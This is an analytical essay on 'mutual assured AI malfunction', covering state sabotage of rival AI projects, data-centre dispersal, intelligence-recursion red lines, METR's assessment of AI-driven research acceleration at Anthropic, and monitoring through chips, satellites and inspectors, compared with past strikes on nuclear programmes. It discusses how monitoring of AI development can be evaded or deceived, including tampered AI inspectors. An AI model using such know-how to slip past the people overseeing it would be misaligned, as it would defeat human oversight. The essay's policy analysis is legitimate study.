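States that have come under attack, or fear it, are considering ways to disperse, protect or hide their data centres. The UAE had planned a single campus of ten square miles with five gigawatts of capacity, but will now probably spread most of the project across the country, according to The Straits Times. Officials are considering putting some of it underground and the most sensitive facilities inside mountains, and they are adding interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles. The first one-gigawatt phase is expected to go ahead largely as planned, with some added protection.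 G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says that work is progressing as planned. Russia is also considering camouflage and underground data centres, according to *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (Cawley, 2026).

These plans are too slow to protect existing data centres, so Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right about the next few years. But they want states to leave their AI projects exposed, and each successful bombing of a data centre gives every government a reason to protect its own projects, which makes later attacks harder.

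Developers may also be able to train a model across many smaller sites. Each site works on its own share of the data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies of the model have learned. Combining less often reduces the need for fast connections but may make training less efficient. Ten sites of 100 megawatts would together have roughly the power of New Carlisle, and destroying one would remove only a tenth of the project's capacity. The smaller sites would also be harder to find. Epoch AI says that its list is incomplete and that data centres below about 100 megawatts are especially easy to miss.

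Many AI chips are outside the giant data centres. *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that the data centres Epoch AI tracked held only 26 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, so destroying all of them would have left about three-quarters intact. Much of the remaining capacity belongs to other companies and countries or is busy with other work, so a developer could not quickly gather it for one project, although a government that considered the project vital could requisition some of it.

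Delaney replies that computing is now very centralised, and that defending it would take so much time, effort and money that China might catch up anyway. This argument is good for the near future but weaker over a longer period, because chips and training methods keep improving. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that developers will eventually be able to surpass today's best models without large data centres. An attacker could then no longer hold the project back by disabling a few buildings.

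### If only missiles are left

Defences will improve faster against some kinds of attack than others. AI can repair software much faster than builders can move a gigawatt of chips underground, so a well-guarded project might become nearly immune to hackers while remaining easy to bomb. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect MAIM to become unstable in this situation. A rival could no longer slow the project quietly, and would have to choose between accepting it and firing missiles at another country.

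The rival would have to make that choice with poor information. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that mistakenly believes its opponent is training the most advanced AI yet in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. If the state attacked the data centre with a computer virus, it might cause an expensive delay and a diplomatic row, but a missile strike could start a nuclear war.

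The danger could arise before hacking becomes useless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that it is enough for one worried state to lack good hackers, or for cyberattacks to do too little damage to a project that frightens it. States with the weakest hackers would lose their milder options first.

Their argument leaves out export controls, which are neither digital sabotage nor an attack. The United States could still restrict China's chip supply if Chinese laboratories became impossible to hack. China has no equally safe way to restrict America's supply, so it is more likely to be left with only missiles. The side that is behind in AI, and has the most to fear, would then have the fewest options short of war.

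### Delay or denial

Suppose that attackers hit a project each time it has been running for $t$ months. Each attack destroys $c$ months of unsaved work and closes the project for $r$ months. The project then advances at a fraction of its normal speed:

$$\frac{t-c}{t+r}.$$

If the attackers strike after every three months of work and each repair takes six months, a project with good checkpoints moves at about a third of its normal speed. It stops completely only if each attack destroys everything achieved since the last one, or if the owner can never repair the damage. Storing copies of the model in several places reduces the work lost in each attack, and spare data centres shorten the time needed to recover.

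The formula also shows why a single attack is much less useful than a campaign. One attack that takes six months to repair extends a twelve-month project to eighteen months. To hold the project at a third of its speed, the attackers have to attack repeatedly, and the owner can use the time between attacks to move chips, add defences or train elsewhere.

Strategic games have produced a similar result. Abecassis describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play the American and Chinese governments. The players often secretly sabotage each other's projects, and both sides keep advancing, but more slowly. Abecassis had never seen hacking, spying or even missile strikes halt AI development in a game. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and the results also depend on what the organisers assume sabotage can do.

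The evidence therefore suggests that sabotage is more likely to delay a rival's AI project than to stop it. A well-prepared developer could probably recover from most cyberattacks in weeks, while a successful strike on a data centre could set it back six months or more, and up to about two years if it had to start again from empty land. To halt a large project for good, an attacker would have to keep destroying data centres faster than the owner could replace them, or cut off the supply of chips for as long as the project needed them. Sustained destruction of data centres would be a war, and cutting off chips would work only against a state that could not make enough good ones for itself.

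The value of a delay depends on why the attacker wants it. By most estimates, China is three to eight months behind the United States, so a six-month delay to American AI could erase most or all of the lead if Chinese developers kept working. The same delay to Chinese AI would roughly double China's lag. Either result might satisfy a state that fears domination, but a state that fears losing control of superintelligence altogether would gain only time, which would help if researchers used it to make such AI safer.

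## Could a state tell when a rival's AI project had become a threat?

If sabotage mostly delays a rival's project, a state has to time it well. A state that attacks too early wrecks a project that might never have become dangerous, but if it waits too long, its rival will already have what it wanted. Under MAIM, each government therefore has to decide which step by its rival would justify sabotage, and then notice when the rival takes it.

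### What a red line needs

Three of Abecassis's seven conditions for deterrence concern the red line, which has to be hard to evade, visible and clearly communicated. Under MAIM the line also has to come early, because sabotage takes time. Let $T$ be the time between crossing the line and gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The watching state needs time $d$ to notice the crossing, $r$ to decide on a response and $s$ to make its sabotage work. The line is useful only if

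$$d + r + s < T.$$

Diplomats faced this problem with Iran. Seismometers would pick up a nuclear test, but by then the bomb would exist. Negotiators therefore argued about "breakout time", the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to keep that time at a year or more.

### A fleet of automated researchers

Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating an intelligence recursion as the point at which a project becomes a threat. They imagine making 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and having the copies design the next generation themselves. Hendrycks has since described the threshold as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects that a recursion would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

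The advantages of this line are that it leaves chatbots, medical research and most other uses of AI alone, and that it targets the process most likely to turn a small lead into a large one. It is much less clear whether a state could police it.

Automation arrives gradually, so there may be no day when a rival could say the line had been crossed. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response, as do Wildeford and Delaney. A laboratory could hand over 90% of its research decisions to AI, then 95%, and keep a few people to approve the rest, staying just short of full automation for as long as it wanted.

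A state could also gain a large advantage before fully automating its AI research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and AI doubles the speed of its research, while people still make some of the decisions. After a year, the leader would have made two years' progress at the old rate. If its rival had not sped up, the lead would have grown from six months to eighteen. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report in May for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automates it fully.

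Drawing the line earlier, at the development of models capable of such research, brings other difficulties. Abecassis points out that AI tends to improve at many things at once, so a company that trains a model to program better will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be even at one task, such as finding software flaws. They can also make a finished model considerably more capable with further training, or with software that lets it use tools and work in teams. A test at the end of the main training run would therefore miss some of what the model could later do.

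The last objection concerns $T$. A company that already uses thousands of AI agents to write ordinary software could direct them to AI research without building or buying anything. Abecassis thinks a recursion might then run too fast for rivals to identify it and respond, and that waiting for one before acting leaves almost no margin for error.

### Arnold's argument

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the fullest account of how monitoring could fail. It appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold describes two kinds of mistake. A government might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that China was racing ahead and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or its spies might miss a powerful new way of designing models, and the other side would reach superintelligence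 unopposed.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Say a government puts the chance that its rival has begun a recursion at one in ten, and then sees a huge purchase of chips. Assume that a rival with a recursion under way would make such a purchase four times in five, and a rival without one would make it one time in five. The chance of a recursion is now

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31,$$

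so more than two-thirds of such alarms would be false.

Arnold traces these mistakes to four difficulties. The first is that states would mostly watch computing power, chips and data centres, which are poor guides to progress when it comes from better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies spent on comparable models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, which suggested that American intelligence had given them little warning. The surprise did the United States little harm because R1 did not put China ahead. But unlike DeepSeek, which published R1, a state bidding for dominance would keep its model secret.

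A laboratory might also make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before a rival understood what had happened. Both governments know this, which could start what Arnold calls a pre-emptive spiral. Each reasons that a rival that suspects it of being close to superintelligence will attack, so it had better attack first. A government with ambiguous evidence could wait for more, but it might decide that retaliation for a mistaken attack would be easier to bear than permanent domination.

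Arnold also expects AI development to be spread out. When he wrote, at least a dozen American laboratories were developing advanced models, some across several sites, and more were doing so in Europe. He thinks China can monitor its rivals more easily than they can monitor China, because Western laboratories have lax security and open societies are easier to spy on. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps American analysts, but their ties to the government and China's strong counterintelligence make them harder to infiltrate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted inspection could help once development is less centralised. Arnold objects that the tools for this do not exist yet and may arrive only after AI has crossed the dangerous thresholds.

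Spying can provoke a conflict. A government with enough access to see how close its rival is to superintelligence could also steal the rival's methods and build it first, so the rival cannot tell monitoring from theft. Each side also has a reason to publish false information that makes it look further behind than it is, and AI could make this deception more convincing.

Arnold does not reject MAIM. He wants states to track algorithms, model designs, data methods, talent and energy as well as chips, and to agree on clear thresholds for action. Tracking more would reduce the chance of missing a threat, but most of the added items are hard to observe because they are in people's heads or companies' private files.

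### Does the line have to be precise?

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Courts similarly enforce inexact standards, such as laws that require people to act "reasonably". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example, but they expect governments to clarify their positions through continuing talks.

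The cyberattack example supports only part of this. It is unclear how much damage a cyberattack would have to do to bring a nuclear response, but everyone would know if the power grid went down. A state watching a rival's AI project may not know whether a recursion has happened. An ambiguous threat can make a cautious government avoid actions that might trigger a response, but it does not help the government that made the threat decide when to act.

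Their second reply is that if talks fail, mild sabotage can show a rival what won't be tolerated. A state that objects to a rival's project can disrupt it slightly, and the rival learns that it has gone too far. This seems right as long as the victim recognises the sabotage and can guess who did it and why. Mild sabotage also limits the harm from a mistake, since a state that has misread its rival has caused a delay rather than a war. But the state still needs some idea of what its rival is doing, or it will sabotage the project at the wrong time.

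Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, and they think this leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. The evidence from late 2026 is more mixed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure, because he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He adds that progress would become much faster even without an intelligence explosion. Months may also be less time than they seem, because $d$, $r$ and $s$ all have to fit inside them.

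### How automated AI research is now

AI already does much of the work in at least one leading laboratory. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that humans made fewer than 10% of the decisions about the direction of its research, but that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help. METR's *Notes* add that Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic can do.

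AI is weaker at having new ideas. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested how well recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could do AI research without internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. The techniques that worked best all resembled published ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, places all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, though OpenAI has released newer models since.

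On this evidence, no company has crossed the line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, although laboratories have unreleased models stronger than the public ones. However, METR staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

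This was close to the best view an outsider could hope for, but it left much unsettled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ben Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach models to reason, and Anthropic may simply have had the same boost a year later.

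OpenAI's figures are more dramatic but no easier to interpret. In November the company published the pretraining losses of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that since February the loss had fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. That could be the start of a recursion. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and may have fixed the problem and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once.

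Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which provides a small test of whether a precise line would help. As Cotra explains, Anthropic crosses the threshold when its progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. The company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra read METR's findings as showing that it already had. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes values below and above the threshold of two. An earlier warning threshold raised a similar doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed it.

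A written definition, a cooperative company and months of work did not produce a clear answer. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same assessment without permission. If the service took four months to conclude that a rival had begun a recursion, and the recursion took six months to produce superintelligence, its government would have two months to choose and carry out a response.

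Foreign analysts can learn something from what the companies themselves disclose. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss figures helps competitors see where the company stands, and anyone can read Anthropic's filing. A government that took over an AI project could stop such disclosures, but analysts would also learn something if they suddenly stopped.

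### Why has nobody attacked yet?

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any state has sabotaged a leading AI project to stop it from reaching superintelligence. The strikes on data centres in the Gulf and Russia were part of ordinary wars.

The absence of known attacks on AI projects is poor evidence for or against mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). States may be waiting to attack until a rival fully automates AI research, which nobody has done. But there would also be no attacks if governments had not noticed how fast AI research is accelerating, did not believe it matters or were afraid to respond. Covert sabotage may also have succeeded without the public hearing of it, because it might look like a software bug.

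If METR is right, AI roughly doubled the pace of research at a leading American company, and no rival visibly retaliated. That gives developers some evidence of what rivals will tolerate. A government that wanted to object to the next doubling would have to explain why it had tolerated this one. Rivals can therefore end up accepting a large advance one step at a time, a pattern known as salami slicing, even when nobody intends it.

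### What spies, satellites, chips and inspectors can reveal

Espionage is the only method on this list that could show, without the rival's consent, whether people still direct the research. Hendrycks and colleagues think one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Messages and internal documents could reveal test results, plans and how many agents a company has working on its next model. But spies see only fragments, and METR's staff could not settle the question even though they could ask Anthropic's researchers directly.

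Satellite images can reveal large data centres, even undeclared ones, and roughly how much power they use, but not what the chips are doing. A data centre used to answer customers' questions and one used for automated research both run many copies of a finished model. Images also don't show improvements in efficiency, which a METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) describes as a very large part of the recent acceleration.

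Chips could help by reporting their location. A landmark at a known position sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. Hendrycks and colleagues say that several landmarks could place a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to identify the country. They also suggest chips that connect only to other approved chips, or that need permission to switch between training models and running them. To confirm that declared chips have not been moved, they suggest tamper-evident cameras.

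These measures would reveal smuggling and large undeclared clusters, but little about a recursion inside a declared data centre. They also work only if chipmakers build them in. The United States could require Nvidia to do so, but China would have to agree before the measures covered its own chips.

Inspectors could learn the most, since they could examine records of what the chips had been running, test unreleased models and interview staff. They would also see secrets worth stealing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. A government would be at least as careful with inspectors from a rival state. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using AI inspectors to avoid this problem, but they call the idea speculative, and each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered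 with the inspector.

Inspectors would also need to know what to measure. Pachocki suggests that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and hold off crossing each one until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but warns that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. An inspector who checked only the loss would have missed the difference between two OpenAI models that Lorica (2026) describes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but one scored 127 on a capability index and the other 149.

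### Threats before inspections, or inspections before threats?

Abecassis objects that using the threat of sabotage to win inspections, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, is circular. To threaten sabotage if a rival crosses a line, a state must be able to tell when the rival has crossed it, which requires the inspections that the threat was supposed to win.

He sees one way to break the circle. A state could threaten things other than dangerous AI projects, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, until its rival lets inspectors in. He calls this apparently unprecedented and says that states have good reason to resist such blackmail. Any access gained this way would also need close scrutiny, because a government forced to admit inspectors may show them only some of its facilities.

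The problem is less circular than Abecassis suggests, because a state already has some information from spies and satellites. It could also make refusing inspection a red line, and treat any very large data centre that stayed closed to inspectors as dangerous. Refusal is easy to see, but an innocent state might refuse for other reasons. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors through much of the 1990s although it had destroyed most of its banned weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003 believing that Iraq still had them.

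### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis proposes drawing the line at the production of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in data centres large enough to develop leading models, both of which a state can already see. Few factories can make the best chips, and the biggest data centres are visible from space. The warning would also come much earlier, since a chip factory takes years to build and its chips then have to be installed and used. Drawing the line there would therefore reduce $d$ and increase $T$ in the inequality.

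The MAIM proposal itself lends support to this. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests, and want governments to track AI chips as they track enriched uranium. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion may prove too close to superintelligence to serve as a line, and say that better transparency would then help states commit to earlier lines. The two sides disagree mainly about the order. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with threats and then build up monitoring, while Abecassis would start with whatever states can monitor now.

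Drawing the line early loses most of the precision that made a recursion an attractive place to draw it. An early line would cover medical research and office software as well as any bid for dominance, and Abecassis concedes that it would delay some of AI's benefits. He intends it to prevent the development of advanced AI altogether, whereas MAIM would let most of that development continue.

A fixed limit on computing power would also weaken as methods improved. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a limit of 1,000 megawatts would have to fall to 125 after three years to have the same effect. Epoch AI finds data centres of about that size easy to miss. Amazon's site at New Carlisle has already passed 1,000 megawatts, so a state that chose that limit today would be asking its rival to switch off computing power it had already built.

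## Would a state attack a rival's AI project?

A government might leave a rival's AI project alone even if it had the means to damage the project and good evidence that the project was dangerous. The rival would not have attacked anyone, and hacking or bombing its laboratories could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to take that risk. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, who studied the question for RAND, an American research organisation, think war is unlikely.

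### What an attacker has to weigh

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) presents a framework for judging how strongly a state would be tempted to attack. According to the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), its four variables are the expected shift in the balance of power, how well different kinds of attack would work, what each would cost, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway.

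A shift in the balance of power creates more pressure to attack if it is large, fast and hard to reverse. A government that expects its rival to grow slightly stronger over twenty years can build more weapons or find allies, but one that expects to be defenceless within a year has no time for either. The political scientist Jack Levy argues that even a limited shift can provoke an attack if it takes the rival across an important military threshold, of which acquiring nuclear weapons is the clearest example. Superintelligence that could disarm a nuclear power would be such a threshold, but AGI might not be. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might prove unworkable. If that process took years, a worried government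 could use the time to catch up.

A state is also more tempted to attack if it expects the attack to work. Sabotage would probably delay a large AI project without ending it, so an attacker should expect to have to repeat it. According to Clark, RAND recommends making attacks even less effective by spreading AI computing across many protected sites with spare capacity. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want AI projects to stay vulnerable, to discourage bids for dominance. But if Burdette and Demelash are right about what tempts attackers, leaving projects vulnerable makes an attack more tempting. A government choosing between these policies has to weigh the risk of a race to superintelligence against the risk of a war over it.

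How much an attacker stands to lose depends on the method. A hacking operation that the victim never traces may do the attacker very little harm. If Chinese missiles hit an American data centre, the United States could respond by destroying Chinese data centres, blocking China's trade or going to war. An exchange of strikes on data centres could hurt the United States more than China, since the largest ones are American, and this gives the United States a reason not to bomb one first.

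A government has less to lose by fighting early if it expects war anyway, or if it expects its rival to make intolerable demands once the rival is stronger. American leaders did not expect to fight Britain, which tested a bomb in 1952, or France, which tested one in 1960. This helps explain why the United States never planned to bomb either country's nuclear programme.

Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that other countries would much prefer accepting a rival's superintelligence to risking a nuclear war if the rival could guarantee that it would share the wealth and never trample them. The underlying problem, in his view, is that no state can make such a guarantee believable, because it could break its word once it was dominant. After the analysis, Delaney thought a war caused by AI was more likely than he had before.

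A government will rarely find that all four variables favour an attack. If they were independent and each had an even chance of favouring one, all four would do so one time in sixteen. But they aren't independent. A leader who becomes convinced that AGI will bring dominance will expect a larger shift in power, and will probably also expect harsher demands from a rival that builds it first.

Burdette and Demelash applied the framework to three scenarios and found that states would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the RAND version of their study, reaches the same conclusion. The finding is a problem for MAIM, which relies mainly on states that are behind to threaten the leader. One plausible reason for it is that a state with AGI would know what the technology could do and might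 be able to use it in the attack, whereas a state without AGI would have to act on a forecast and face a stronger opponent.

The early nuclear age is a partial test of the monopoly case. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly, despite proposals like Bertrand Russell's. American intelligence had expected the monopoly to last several years longer, so there was little sense of a deadline.

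### What leaders believe

According to the RAND study, a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will cause explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that the first state's advantage will last. Leaders' beliefs about AGI could lead them to attack or do nothing even if those beliefs were wrong.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become would help leaders prepare for it, but it would also give them a reason to attack a rival's project. If nobody explains it, leaders may stay calm until a rival's sudden progress surprises them, and that would be a bad time to start thinking about the problem.

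Exercises with human players provide some support for RAND's finding. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants work through an imaginary AI crisis in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one scenario, Two Moonshots, players who saw an advantage in being first favoured a more aggressive response. Players in the tabletop games that Abecassis describes often used covert sabotage, which suggests that people turn to it fairly readily.

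These exercises don't show how often real governments would attack, because Abecassis's sample is small and players don't face the consequences of starting a war. The exercises are more useful for finding out which beliefs make people aggressive.

Some analysts think the beliefs are mistaken. According to *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, AGI could make better decisions than people and would certainly make faster ones, but armies that used it would still face many of the difficulties that make decisive victory rare in wars between great powers. Policymakers who agreed would have little reason to rush towards AGI in secret, and preventive war over it should be unlikely.

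This argument is convincing for AGI that performs like a very able general staff, but less so for superintelligence, which might develop weapons or methods with no precedent in past wars. It also restrains only leaders who accept it.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

No attack on a leading AI project is known, so the closest precedent is nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which attackers targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Some of these attacks were part of wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War. In other cases, governments seriously considered an attack but did not carry it out.

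The best-known case of restraint is the American decision not to attack China's nuclear programme. In July 1963, President Kennedy instructed his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also examined air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. A State Department study concluded in 1964 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

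Israel judged a similar danger differently in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Israel is much smaller than the United States, and its leaders thought that a few Iraqi bombs could destroy it. Iraq was already fighting Iran and was in no position to open a second front. The UN Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, but Israel suffered few other consequences. Iraq went on to build a larger and more secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991.

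In September 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert. President George W. Bush had declined an Israeli request to bomb it, partly because American intelligence had found a reactor but no clear evidence of a weapons programme. Israel did not publicly admit to the attack until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. Because neither government acknowledged that a reactor had been destroyed, Syria could choose not to retaliate without being obviously humiliated. A state that sabotaged a rival's AI project could try to give the rival the same choice by keeping the attack secret, although a strike on a large commercial data centre would be much harder to hide.

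Iran was a stronger target and did retaliate. Israel began bombing its nuclear sites and military leaders in June 2025, and nine days later the United States joined in and struck three sites, including a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and a smaller number at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days, but about eight months later the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again. This time the fighting spread to countries and companies that had little to do with Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran's targets included Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

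In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined all the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack if they believed the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and that they would accept serious consequences to stop a country that seemed threatening enough. The data did not support earlier scholars' argument that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deters such attacks.

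The attacks on Syria and Iran came after the period Fuhrmann and Kreps studied but fit their finding well. Israel regarded both countries as dangerous enemies and attacked despite the risk of retaliation. On this evidence, Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a sufficiently frightened state will use force against a technology programme. The evidence is much weaker for the United States and China, because the countries in Fuhrmann's count had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

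### When the target has nuclear weapons

A closer comparison is the Soviet Union's conflict with China in 1969. After border clashes that March, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. China had tested its first bomb less than five years earlier and had a small arsenal, while the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads. The Soviet Union still did not attack, and the two governments began talks that autumn. Historians disagree about how serious the threat was. The United States opposed an attack, and a long war with a country of some 800 million people would have been unattractive even if China had had no nuclear weapons.

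China had roughly 600 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025, which makes it a far more dangerous target now than in the past. If either the United States or China bombed the other's data centres, it could not be confident of surviving a full nuclear response.

Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack on the states that own them. Ukraine has bombed Russian data centres, as well as the bombers that carry Russia's nuclear weapons, and Russia has not responded with a nuclear attack. But Russia had invaded Ukraine, so the two countries were already at war. An unprovoked strike by China on the United States, or the reverse, would start a war.

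Whether an attack is worthwhile can depend on the method, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a government rates nuclear war as a loss of 100 and domination by its rival as a loss of 50. Bombing the rival's data centres would reduce the chance of domination by 20 percentage points, which would reduce the expected loss by 10, so bombing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than 10 points. Hacking the project might reduce the chance of domination by just 4 points, a gain of 2, but if it raised the chance of nuclear war by half a point, the added expected loss would be only 0.5. A government that considered bombing too dangerous might therefore still be willing to hack the project.

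Leaders who think domination would be as bad as nuclear war would accept twice as much risk in each case, up to 20 points for bombing. The RAND study describes the most extreme form of this danger. If leaders believed that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, and that they could stop it without causing a general war, they "might roll the iron dice". They would need to hold both beliefs, and the second is hard to hold, at least about missile strikes, if the rival has a secure second-strike capability.

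### Catching up instead

A state that is behind can also avoid domination by catching up. The Soviet Union did this after its spies stole the design of an American plutonium bomb. Its first nuclear test, in 1949, used a close copy.

Chinese AI developers have a similar reason to leave American laboratories running, because they have trained their own models partly on the answers of American ones. An attack would deprive them of models to copy and would probably lead American companies to improve their security. Delaney expects that the United States will not be able to stop China from tracking technical developments inside American AI projects. If so, China would know roughly how far ahead the Americans were and might be able to copy some of their work. While the gap is only months, watching and copying looks much safer than war.

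States would have less hope of catching up if an intelligence recursion widened the gap quickly. A stolen model might then be out of date before the thief had learned to use it. Clark explains that states feel less need to attack when they have time to catch up, while an AI that improved itself and changed the military balance very quickly would make attacks more likely. The hope of catching up is therefore a strong restraint today, but it would be weakest when a rival was closest to superintelligence.

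The United States might face the same choice if China got ahead. CNAS recommends preparing to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first. Stokes acknowledges that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to steal technical secrets. If they could not learn to do it in time, the United States would have fewer alternatives to an attack.

### What Washington is discussing

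Stokes's report, published in August 2026, is the most prominent recent American proposal to plan for such an attack. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and considers four situations: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, or both have it. It recommends a scenario exercise in which American officials would work out when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project.

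The possible interventions range from diplomacy and spying to cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including preventive strikes before the system exists. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He compared this to how earlier policymakers came to understand nuclear weapons, by starting from the science and then considering what it meant for policy. These details come from *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 whose title calls the proposal extremely reckless.

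Stokes does not recommend an attack now. He describes strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com. In his report, he also recommends diplomatic channels with China and doubts that AGI would automatically make either country dominant. If he is right about that, the case for bombing is weaker, because there would be less to prevent and more time to respond.

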